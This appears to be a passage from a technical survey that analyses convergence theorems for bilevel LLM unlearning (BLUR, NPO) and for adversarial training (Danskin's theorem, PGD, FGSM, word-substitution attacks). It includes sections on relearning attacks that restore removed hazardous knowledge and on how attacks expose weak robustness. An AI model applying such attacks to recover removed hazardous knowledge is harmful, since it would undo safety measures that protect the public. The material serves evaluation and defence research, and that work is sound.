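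minimize r(θ) over all θ in Θ, where Θ is the set of minimizers of f.

The retain loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The forget loss is usually that of negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization*:

f(θ) = average over the forget set of (2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β).

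Here π is the probability the current model gives to a forget-set answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant, often 0.1. The loss falls towards zero as π does.

### The update rule and the theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues write η for the step size and use γ for a positive weight on the forget gradient. Each step of BLUR is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηu, with u = γ∇f + ∇r − (⟨∇f, ∇r⟩/‖∇f‖²)∇f.

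The last term removes the retain gradient's component along the forget gradient. Suppose ∇f = (1, 0), ∇r = (−2, 3) and γ = 1. A small step against the plain sum of the gradients, (−1, 3), raises the forget loss, while a small step against BLUR's update, (1, 3), lowers it. In general ⟨∇f, u⟩ = γ‖∇f‖², so to first order the retain term never raises the forget loss.

The theorem assumes that f and r have Lipschitz gradients, with constants L_f and L_r. It also assumes that a single number C bounds the size of both losses and both gradients everywhere. With C₁ = (2 + γ)C, it follows that

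average of ‖∇f(θₜ)‖² over T steps ≤ 2C/(Tηγ) + L_f ηC₁²/(2γ).

The proof is a short descent argument. One step changes f by at most −ηγ‖∇f‖² + (L_f/2)η²‖u‖². No update is longer than C₁, and f cannot fall by more than 2C in total, so summing over the T steps and dividing by Tηγ gives the bound. The bound's second term does not shrink as T grows, because the retain part of the update keeps moving the weights even when the forget gradient is small.

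The assumption about C is false as stated, because cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct text approaches zero. However, the proof needs C only along the path of training, where a finite value may exist. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) defends a related assumption for its own unlearning method, that the scores from which a model computes its probabilities stay bounded, on the grounds that normalization layers and finite-precision arithmetic keep them bounded in practice. If the scores lie between −20 and 20 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the loss on one token is at most about 50. A developer would still learn the actual values of C and L_f only from a finished run, and L_f varies by orders of magnitude in measurements on deep networks.

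### A zero gradient in place of a minimum

A solution of the bilevel problem satisfies f(θ) = f*. Nobody can guarantee reaching the minimum of a non-convex loss, so Reisizadeh and colleagues aim for ∇f = 0 instead. This substitution matters for unlearning because a model that has memorized the forget set can satisfy ∇f = 0 before unlearning begins.

Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient of the NPO loss on one example is W∇log π, where W = 2π^β/(π^β + π₀^β), π is the probability the model gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. At the original model, W is 1. If that model has memorized the answer, log π is close to its maximum of zero, so its gradient is small. For example, in a model with one parameter z and π = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the NPO gradient is W(1 − π). At a starting probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01. With β = 0.1, the gradient is about 0.40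 when the probability has fallen to one in a million, and it drops to 0.1 only when π is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. The memorizing model therefore passes a test that requires a squared gradient of at most 0.01, while a model that has almost completely lost the answer fails it.

Long answers easily reach such low probabilities, since twenty tokens with a probability of 0.23 each are enough. An unlearned model can then pass the test too, so the developer can tell which kind of model they have from the value of f, but not from a pass. In the example, f is 13.9 at the start and 4.5 at one in a million.

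The condition on the retain loss has a different weakness. Reisizadeh and colleagues require ∇r + ζ∇f = 0 for some number ζ, together with ∇f = 0. These imply ∇r = 0, which is seldom true at a solution of the bilevel problem. A smoothed version of their toy example shows this. Let f be zero for θ between −1 and 1 and (|θ| − 1)² outside, and let r = (θ − 2)². The minimizer of f with the lowest r is θ = 1, where r has slope −2. The slope of r is zero only at θ = 2, where the slope of f is not zero, so no value of θ satisfies both equations.

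When BLUR starts from θ = −3 with a small step size, θ approaches −1. With only one parameter, the correction cancels the whole retain gradient, so the update is γ∇f. Both f and u approach zero, as the theory predicts, but r approaches 9, its highest value on the set of minimizers. In the conference version, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2026) replace the two equations with tolerances, ‖∇f‖² ≤ ε₀ and ‖∇r + ζ∇f‖² ≤ ε₁. This removes the contradiction, because ζ can be very large when ∇f is small, but points just below −1 also satisfy the tolerances. The example is extreme, since most of the retain gradient usually remains after the correction in a network with billions of parameters, but the theorem does not exclude such a case.

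*OFMU* (2025), which presents another bilevel unlearning method, similarly proves that a growing penalty forces the gradient of the inner objective to zero. The inner loop is supposed to maximize that objective, but the gradient is also zero at a minimum.

### Saddles, plateaus and poor minima

The result that gradient descent avoids saddles from a random start does not cover BLUR. BLUR starts from trained weights, and its update is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

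Gradients can also be small on a plateau. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 50 weights in turn, each equal to 0.5, and should output 1 when its input is 1. The squared error is almost 1, yet each entry of the gradient has a magnitude of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. *Channel Normalization in Convolutional Neural Network avoids Vanishing Gradients* (2019) proves that the number of steps gradient descent needs to leave such a region can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Normalization layers prevent this particular failure, and current language models have them.

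Some theorems do connect stationary points with low loss. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) treats networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. From a suitable start, all the poor stationary points have a higher loss than the starting weights. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it cannot reach them and ends at zero loss. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee. Gradient descent from one random start avoids bad local minima with high probability, but it may stop at a good point that is not optimal. Both results concern small networks trained from scratch, whereas an unlearning run starts at the original model, which is the most worrying stationary point.

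The gradient may also stay large in a successful run, as it did for image classifiers on ImageNet. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), a retitled version of Tran and colleagues' study, concludes that a small gradient may be the wrong criterion for convergence in practice.

### Whether a minimizer exists

Language models compute probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a positive probability for any finite weights. The NPO loss is therefore always above zero. If training can push π arbitrarily close to zero, f approaches zero without reaching it. The set Θ is then empty, and BLUR's bilevel problem has no solution.

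Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. Under their conditions, with gradient descent on the NPO loss, the weights' distance from their starting point grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of steps. With gradient ascent on the ordinary loss, an older unlearning method, the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. They consider the slower divergence NPO's main advantage. According to *Theory III* (2019), the weights of an ordinary one-layer classifier trained with an exponential loss also grow roughly logarithmically over time once the network classifies all its examples correctly.

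A missing minimizer does little harm when developers minimize a single loss, because they can stop once the loss is low enough. It matters more in BLUR, which minimizes the retain loss over a set Θ that is empty if f has no minimizer. Replacing Θ with all weights for which f is at most some ε would give a nonempty set, but the answer would then depend on ε. Assuming bounded scores doesn't help either, because a minimum may then exist at the edge of the permitted region, where the gradient need not be zero.

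Toufikuzzaman and colleagues avoid the problem with a different forget loss. For each token it is

max(0, τ log V − H),

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, V the size of the vocabulary and τ a constant such as 0.7. The loss is exactly zero once the model is uncertain enough. With 32,000 tokens and τ = 0.7, this means as uncertain as a uniform choice among about 1,400 tokens. A developer can confirm that f = f* by seeing that the loss is zero, without any convergence theorem. The zero-gradient test would still be misleading, because a model that is nearly certain of every token also has a small gradient under this loss.

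*Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) derives that the loss of certain networks with weight decay has no stationary points, apart from trivial ones. This happens when rescaling a group of weights leaves the output unchanged, as a normalization layer directly after them can ensure. Shrinking those weights then lowers the decay term and changes nothing else in the loss, so the loss has a nonzero gradient wherever they are not all zero.

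### The average, the best and the last model

The theorem bounds the average squared gradient over a run, so at least one model produced during the run meets the bound, but the final model may not. Suppose the squared gradient is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps. Over 1,024 steps the average is about 0.011, but the squared gradient at the last step is 1.

Reisizadeh and colleagues nevertheless remark that ∇f(θₜ) approaches zero as t goes to infinity. This does not follow from the theorem. The remark relies on the step size

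η = (2/C₁)√(C/(L_f T)),

which depends on the planned number of steps T. A developer who plans for a larger T must use a smaller step from the beginning, which produces a different run. The bounds for 1,000 steps and for a million steps therefore describe different sequences of models, and their shrinking says nothing about the limit of any one sequence. If the developer keeps one step size, the second term of the bound never goes away.

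The claim can be repaired by shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/t. A standard argument then shows that the forget gradient approaches zero, provided the other assumptions hold. But BLUR's experiments on the MUSE and WMDP benchmarks used constant learning rates.

Developers often choose which model to keep by its test scores, and a theorem about gradients does not help them choose. Reisizadeh and colleagues evaluated their models on the MUSE benchmark and kept the best one. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent produced its best forgetting at the sixth step, after which the model deteriorated drastically.

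### How many steps the bound requires

Inserting the recommended step size into the theorem gives

average of ‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2C₁√(L_f C)/(γ√T).

The paper prints half this value, apparently because of an arithmetic error. With γ = 1, as in most of the experiments, and assumed values of C = 10 and L_f = 1,000, the bound is 6,000/√T. It falls to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gradient length of 0.1, after 3.6 × 10¹¹ steps, or 9 × 10¹⁰ by the printed formula. With the same constants, plain gradient descent on f alone needs at most 4 million steps, because no retain term disturbs it.

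A second inequality in the theorem bounds ‖∇f‖² + ‖u‖², the quantity relevant to the retain loss. This bound shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ steps, or 6 × 10²⁰ after restoring a factor of C that disappears partway through the proof.

These constants are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for BLUR. A tighter estimate of the length of u would reduce 3.6 × 10¹¹ to 8 × 10¹⁰, and with C = 1 and L_f = 1 the original formula gives 360,000. The comparison with actual runs depends less on such choices. On news articles, BLUR ran for about 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the first term of the bound 80C. The theorem already assumes that no gradient is longer than C, so the squared gradient is at most C². For any C below 80, the theorem therefore adds nothing to this assumption, whatever the value of L_f. With the illustrative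 constants, the theorem gives a bound of 811, while the assumption alone gives 100. The actual gradient may still have been small.

The theorem also assumes exact gradients over the whole forget and retain sets. The experiments used batches of 4 to 32 examples, so the update removed the conflict between noisy estimates of those two gradients.

### What the experiments measured

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested BLUR on three benchmarks. TOFU asks questions about 200 invented authors, and its forget10 task is to unlearn 10% of the authors. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, each with four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. MUSE-News tests whether a model has unlearned a set of news articles. The table shows results for BLUR with the NPO forget loss.

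| Test | Original model | NPO | BLUR | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU forget10, forget quality | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| TOFU forget10, utility | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| WMDP-Bio, accuracy | 63.7% | 42.5% | 27.6% | – |
| MMLU after WMDP unlearning | 58.1% | 40.0% | 48.4% | – |
| MUSE-News, verbatim memorization | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| MUSE-News, knowledge of forget set | 63.9 | 43.9 | 29.0 | 33.1 |
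| MUSE-News, knowledge of retain set | 55.2 | 37.5 | 46.7 | 55.0 |
| MUSE-News, privacy leakage | −99.8 | 109.4 | 109.5 | 0.0 |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, so NPO passes too, and the gap between 0.08 and 0.91 looks larger than it is. The WMDP results are clearer. BLUR did even better there with the loss from RMU, a method that steers the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to 26.9%, while MMLU stayed at 57.0%. That run took 150 steps with γ = 0.00125, a value for which the bound would require about 10¹⁷ steps with the same illustrative C and L_f.

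The theorem doesn't directly apply to any of these results, because it bounds the forget gradient and the table reports no gradients. It also cannot explain BLUR's advantage over NPO, because minimizing a fixed weighted sum of two smooth losses has a convergence theorem too, with a faster rate. The identity ⟨∇f, u⟩ = γ‖∇f‖² does explain why the retain term interferes less with forgetting.

The bound predicts little about how the choice of γ affects unlearning. On MUSE-News, raising γ from 1.0 to 1.1 increased the remaining knowledge of the forget set from 29.0 to 46.7, even though the same change improves the bound at the recommended step size by about 6%.

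The privacy score raises doubts about the objective itself. It measures how well an attacker can tell which texts were in the training data, with a target of 0. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues explain that high positive values nominally indicate over-unlearning. In that case, the model predicts the removed articles so poorly that an attacker can identify them. The NPO loss keeps falling as the model gives the removed text lower probabilities, whereas a retrained model gives ordinary probabilities to text it has never seen. Verbatim memorization also overshoots, since BLUR scores 0 and the retrained model scores 20.8. Converging closer to the infimum of f would therefore move the model further from the goal. On the book part of MUSE, the privacy score was −22.6, which is below the target.

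Toufikuzzaman and colleagues later ran BLUR with five random seeds as a baseline for their own method. On the smaller TOFU task, which removes 5% of the authors, utility was 0.52, as in the original paper. On forget10 it averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.14, where Reisizadeh and colleagues reported 0.55. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues may have tuned a competing method less carefully, although the main settings were the same. The theorem applies equally to the good runs and the collapsed ones.

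### Relearning

An attacker with access to the weights can fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the removed material. A small forget gradient offers no protection against this, because the developer's gradient is W∇log π while the attacker follows ∇log π. In the one-parameter example, when π has fallen to 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, the developer's gradient is 0.1 and the attacker's is almost exactly 1, its maximum.

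In the conference version, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned their BLUR-unlearned MUSE-News model on 600 samples from the forget set. Verbatim memorization rose from 0 to 48.4, compared with 58.4 in the original model, and knowledge of the forget set rose from 29.0 to 50.3. With NPO, the two scores reached 56.6 and 57.6, so BLUR slowed the recovery somewhat. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' method uses a forget loss with an attainable minimum, but its combined score still fell by 69% on average after one pass over the forget set. They suspect that training stops when the material has only just disappeared from the output.

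According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), relearning restores removed knowledge because existing methods mostly change the model's internal representations along a few dominant directions, and those changes are easy to reverse. Changes along minor directions last longer. *KUDA* (2026) cites work in which the knowledge returned without retraining on the removed material, after fine-tuning on the retain set or storing the weights at lower precision. It concludes that current methods tend to obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

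Resistance to relearning can be misleading too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B from unlearning experiments on WMDP. Relearning raised the RMU version's accuracy on the hazardous questions by 27 percentage points. Some versions recovered little because unlearning had ruined their general abilities, so a relearning test is informative only alongside a test of those abilities.

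## Exact inner solutions in adversarial training

A developer who runs an unlearning method can at least compute the forget loss of the finished model. In adversarial training even the training loss is uncertain, because it depends on how well the attack solves the inner problem. For a single training picture, with ℓ(θ, δ) as the loss under the disturbance δ, the quantity to minimize is the robust loss

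R(θ) = maximum over δ in S of ℓ(θ, δ).

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, S contained all changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.

Developers usually search for the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD here changes δ step by step to raise the loss, and moves δ back into S whenever it leaves. The developer then treats the disturbed picture as an ordinary training example and takes one gradient step on the weights. That step needs a justification, because the worst disturbance may change when the weights change.

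### Danskin's theorem

John Danskin published the relevant theorem in the 1960s. It assumes that S is compact (for pictures, closed and bounded), that ℓ is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that the gradient ∇ℓ with respect to θ varies continuously with θ and δ. Call a disturbance worst-case if it attains the maximum in R(θ). Under these conditions R has a slope in every direction h, which equals

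maximum of ⟨h, ∇ℓ(θ, δ)⟩ over all worst-case δ.

If there is only one worst-case δ, R is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇ℓ(θ, δ). The worst-case δ changes with θ, but this change does not affect R to first order, so adversarial training does not need the second term of a hypergradient.

The conditions above do not include convexity, although *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) describes the step from this theorem to neural networks as an intuition that researchers carried over despite the lack of convexity. Deep networks fail to meet the conditions in other ways. The kinks of ReLU units are again a minor problem, but PGD may not find a worst-case δ. Even if it always did, the conclusion that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem would still be wrong.

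### A false corollary

Their corollary applies to any worst-case δ, even when there are others. It states that −∇ℓ(θ, δ), if nonzero, is a descent direction for R, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the robust loss.

Suppose ℓ(θ, δ) = δθ, where θ is a single weight and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The attacker maximizes the loss by choosing δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when θ is negative, so the robust loss is R(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is worst-case. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a descent step of size γ moves θ to −γ. This raises the robust loss from 0 to γ, however small γ is.

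Since θ = 0 is already the minimum here, no direction could have lowered the loss. A second weight removes this excuse. Let

ℓ(θ, δ) = 2δθ₁ + θ₂, so that R(θ) = 2|θ₁| + θ₂.

At (0, 1) the robust loss is 1 and every δ is again worst-case. For δ = 1 the gradient is (2, 1), and a step with γ = 0.1 leads to (−0.2, 0.9), where the robust loss is 1.3. For δ = 0 the gradient is (0, 1), and the same step size lowers the robust loss to 0.9. Both disturbances solve the inner problem exactly, but only δ = 0 gives a useful update.

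In their proof, Mądry and colleagues apply Danskin's formula to the direction +∇ℓ and find a positive slope, which shows that moving with the gradient raises R. They wrongly infer from this that moving against the gradient lowers R. The inference is valid for a differentiable function, but the maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and pointed out that the failure does not depend on the learning rate. Cevher, one of the co-authors, uses the one-weight example above in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*.

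### How much the error matters

Exact ties between worst cases are rare. By Danskin's theorem, R is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable at almost every θ. Wherever R is differentiable, the loss has the same gradient in θ at every worst-case disturbance, and the corollary is correct.

Near-ties can still make steps of realistic size increase the robust loss. At (0.001, 1), the only worst case is δ = 1 and −(2, 1) is a descent direction, but the robust loss falls only if the step size γ is below about 0.0013. With γ = 0.1, it rises from 1.002 to 1.298.

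There is some evidence that near-ties are common in real networks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack, they found local maxima with similar losses that lay about as far apart as random points in S. Cevher shows the same pattern and concludes that worst-case disturbances are typically not unique. However, similar losses do damage only if the gradients with respect to the weights also conflict, as (2, 1) and (−2, 1) do, and neither set of measurements covers that.

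Training can also make progress through steps that raise the loss. When the run continues from (0.001, 1), the first step leads to (−0.199, 0.9), where the worst case is δ = −1 and the gradient is (−2, 1). The second step leads to (0.001, 0.8), with a robust loss of 0.802. θ₁ oscillates while θ₂ keeps falling, much as in training at the edge of stability.

For losses that are convex in θ, a guarantee survives without the corollary. Suppose the attack always returns a δₜ whose loss is within e of the true maximum. Then R(θₜ) is at most ℓ(θₜ, δₜ) + e. For any fixed weights u, R(u) is at least ℓ(u, δₜ), because the attacker could have used δₜ there too. Convexity gives

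R(θₜ) − R(u) ≤ ⟨∇ℓ(θₜ, δₜ), θₜ − u⟩ + e.

The average of R(θₜ) − R(u) is then at most D²/(2γT) + γG²/2 + e, by the algebraic identity used earlier to test convexity. With the earlier values, this bound is 0.1 + e. An individual step may still fail to lower the robust loss. In 2020, Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan proved a corresponding result for losses that are smooth but not convex in θ. It guarantees a kind of near-stationary point, up to an error that grows with e.

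The false corollary is therefore a smaller problem than it looks if e is small. A developer can show that e is large by finding a stronger attack. Showing that e is small requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, which certified training computes, because a failed search doesn't rule out stronger attacks.

### The remedy and its results

By Danskin's formula, a true descent direction h must have a negative inner product with the gradient at every worst-case disturbance. The steepest such direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of these gradients. In the two-weight example, the shortest weighted average of the gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), so a step in the direction (0, −1) lowers the robust loss.

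Latorre and colleagues based a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this reading of the theorem. It approximates the set of worst cases by attacking each image several times. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster than with ordinary PGD training, and training was more stable. The accepted version of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports the faster rise only early in training and only for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch.

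For networks with ReLU and batch normalization, PGD training still performed better, and the researchers say that current theory cannot explain this. So the corrected direction helped under conditions close to those of the theorem but not in a standard type of image classifier. One possible reason is that the bouncing in the example does little harm. DDi also needs good approximations to all the worst cases, and PGD may fail to find even one.

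### When the attack misses the maximum

A poor attack can do more harm than an unlucky choice between exact solutions. Consider

ℓ(θ, δ) = δ²(2 + δθ), with δ between −1 and 1,

at θ = 0.5. The maximum is 2.5, at δ = 1, and there is a lesser peak of 1.5 at δ = −1. Gradient ascent with small steps reaches the true maximum if it starts at a positive δ and the lesser peak if it starts at a negative one. The gradient with respect to θ is δ³, which is 1 at the maximum and −1 at the lesser peak. With a random start, half of the training steps therefore move θ the wrong way, and on average θ does not move at all. An attack that starts exactly at δ = 0 stays there, because the slope is zero, and gives a zero gradient for θ as well.

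Ten restarts per step would reduce the share of wrong steps to about one in a thousand. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. That reasoning fails in this example because the wrong steps cancel the right ones over time.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* addresses the case where PGD stops at a local maximum that isn't the global one. It restricts S, the set of allowed perturbations, to a smaller set S′ in which that maximum is the highest point, and applies Danskin's theorem to S′. The resulting step makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. But S′ changes from step to step, so these gains need not add up to progress on any fixed objective. In the example, S′ alternates between the negative and the positive half of S.

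Mądry and colleagues report a drastic case of a poor inner solution from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in a single step. They trained the same large network separately on ordinary pictures, on FGSM attacks and on seven-step PGD attacks. The table shows the accuracy of each version on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
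|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

A developer who watched only the second network's training loss would have seen excellent progress, although the network had no robustness to a slightly more thorough attack. It did better on images attacked with FGSM than on untouched ones because FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network could learn to recognize them.

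The third network does not collapse in this way, but its accuracy still falls by about four percentage points when the attack takes more steps. On the images that account for this drop, the longer attack found perturbations that the seven-step attack used in training missed. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attack went from 40 steps to 100 steps with 20 restarts.

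Even specialized test attacks often stop too early. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two algorithms from AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks for measuring robustness, for more steps than the default on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100. For many images, the best perturbation appeared only after the default limit, and for some, even 500 or 1,000 steps may have been too few. They also warn that an attack far from optimal can mislead the training step.

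The solver stops when it has nearly satisfied the constraints and reached an approximately stationary point. This is better than running a fixed number of steps because it shows when a search is unfinished. However, a stationary δ can still be a local maximum below the global one, so the rule does not bound e from above.

### Proofs that assume a perfect attack

Researchers have nevertheless proved that adversarial training converges for some networks. According to Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), earlier proofs for non-linear networks take the attack as given and do not analyse how to compute it. Ruiqi Gao, Tianle Cai and colleagues showed in 2019 that training reaches a small robust training error, but their proof requires the network's width to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In 2020, Yi Zhang, Orestis Plevrakis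 and colleagues reduced this to polynomial growth. Both guarantees cover only the attack used in training. A guarantee of this kind for FGSM would be consistent with the second row of the table.

Mianjy and Arora analyse the attack itself. Their network has one hidden layer with leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero. There are two classes, and a flat boundary must separate them with a margin r larger than the attack size s. Each training step uses a fresh example. For inputs of length at most 1 and α = 1, which makes the network linear, some model produced during training has an expected robust error of at most 2ε after

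128(1 + s)²/((r − s)²ε²)

steps. With r = 0.2, s = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is about 6.2 million steps for a robust error of 10%. If the margin shrinks to 0.11, the number rises to about 620 million.

With α = 0.1, the bound is about 50 times larger. The theorem also covers only confident errors. For an attack of size 0.1, an error counts only if the wrong output reaches at least 18% of the largest magnitude that an input of length 1 can produce. Mianjy and Arora extend the result to arbitrarily small errors by shrinking the output layer's weights, but this shrinks every output in the same proportion, so the threshold remains 18% of the largest magnitude.

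The proof covers both levels of the min-max problem, which is an advance. However, it assumes data that satisfy a margin condition, and a linear classifier would suffice for such data, as the paper acknowledges. Photographs of cats and dogs do not satisfy this condition, so the theorem does not apply to a deep network trained on them.

### Exact solutions without convergence

Even with perfect attacks, adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge to a robust classifier. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a linear classifier whose trainer and attacker take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even though the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone)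 and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust.

The loss δθ behaves in the same way if θ must also lie between −1 and 1. When δ = 1, the best weight is θ = −1. The best disturbance is then δ = −1, which makes the best weight θ = 1, and the cycle repeats. The robust loss stays at 1 forever, although θ = 0 would make it zero. In the model of Balcan and colleagues, inputs contain robust and non-robust features. In its summary of that work, *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes the failure to the trainer falsely fitting the non-robust features.

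The result shows that solving both levels exactly does not guarantee convergence in general. It does not imply that deep adversarial training will cycle, because in practice the developer takes only a small step before attacking again, and on |θ|, small steps of decreasing size do bring θ toward zero.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved a broader negative result in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2021). They study approximate local min-max points, where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. For smooth losses with linear constraints and a suitable tolerance, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for either problem. They also show that any method that relies on loss values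 and gradients needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially in at least one of the required accuracy 1/ε, the smoothness constant, the Lipschitz constant and the number of variables. For plain minimization, projected gradient descent finds the corresponding points efficiently.

The hardness result may not carry over to adversarial training, because its proof uses constraints that link the two players' variables, whereas an attacker on images has the same set S whatever the weights are. It is also a worst-case result, and real networks may be easier. Still, it is a reason not to expect a convergence theorem for min-max problems as general as the one for smooth minimization.

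### The wrong loss for the attacker

Even an attack that maximizes ℓ exactly can fail to fool the classifier. Developers care about wrong labels but train on cross-entropy. This substitution is sound for the trainer because a wrong label means that the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, and hence a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a low loss implies few errors. But the attacker needs a high loss to imply an error, and Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that it does not.

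In a simplified version of their example, an attacker can choose between two disturbances to an input, and the classifier has ten classes. Under the first disturbance, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Under the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. An attacker maximizing cross-entropy picks the first, because its loss is 2.21 compared with 0.71 for the second. The classifier therefore still answers correctly, although it would have misclassified the input under the second disturbance.

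If the true maximum of the cross-entropy is below 0.69 for a picture, no permitted disturbance changes the label. That is the guarantee Mądry and colleagues had in mind, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual formulation voids all guarantees of robustness. Their objection applies when the maximum is higher, as it must be for the more than half of CIFAR-10 test pictures on which attacks succeeded. The developer then cannot tell from a high loss whether an adversarial example exists, and training on the highest-loss disturbance might not remove the ones that cause errors.

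Their remedy gives the two sides different objectives. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy, while the attacker maximizes the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An adversarial example exists exactly when the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted disturbances is positive. The attack, called BETA, runs one search per wrong class, or nine on CIFAR-10. Each search is still non-concave, however, so it can stop at a local maximum below the largest one.

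In experiments, the new attack matched AutoAttack. Training with the corrected objective produced networks about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, but it avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images declines late in training even though the training loss keeps improving.

With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximizers, but the choice of loss can still decide whether PGD reaches them. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the score in favour of the correct class. At z = 20 its slope is about two billionths, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow when the network is confident. Mianjy and Arora instead use −log(1 + eᶻ), whose slope there is almost exactly −1. They tested both losses on an ordinarily trained network that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart, with disturbances of Euclidean length up to 2. The attack using cross-entropy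 caused errors on 0.3% of test images, and the attack using their loss caused errors on 25.6%. On CIFAR-10, training with a multi-class version of their loss made hardly any difference.

### Text classifiers and language models

In text, the inner problem is discrete. If an attacker may keep each of 20 words or replace it with any of nine synonyms, there are 10²⁰ versions of the sentence, and gradient ascent cannot move directly from one to another. Many methods therefore perturb the vectors that represent words inside the network, where gradient ascent is possible, although most points near a word's vector correspond to no word. If the permitted region includes the vectors of all the synonyms, the maximum loss over that region is at least as high as the loss from any real substitution. Gradient ascent may not reach that maximum, so the loss the developer observes can be higher or lower than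 the real worst case.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested such methods, including DDi, on a classifier of film reviews. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words. In the last column, the attacker rescaled the model's confidence to a realistic level, searched for adversarial examples on the rescaled model, and then applied them to the original model.

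| Model | No attack | TextFooler | TextFooler after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary training, confidence raised | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD on word vectors | 88.2% | 19.9% | – |
| PGD on word vectors, normalized gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

In the second row, raising the confidence means dividing all the scores by the same small number, which leaves every label unchanged. The two ordinary models therefore have the same adversarial examples, yet measured robustness tripled because the attack could no longer detect which changes helped. DDi's apparent gain had the same cause. Raina and colleagues traced it to the method's normalization of gradients, which made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. These results show that a failed inner search can easily be mistaken for robustness,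 though they do not refute the mathematics behind DDi.

They also found smaller gains that remained after rescaling. Training with all scores divided by 200, which forces the network to push them further apart, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 26.8%. Adding examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, raised accuracy against that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, but raised accuracy against TextFooler only from 17.8% to 22.4%.

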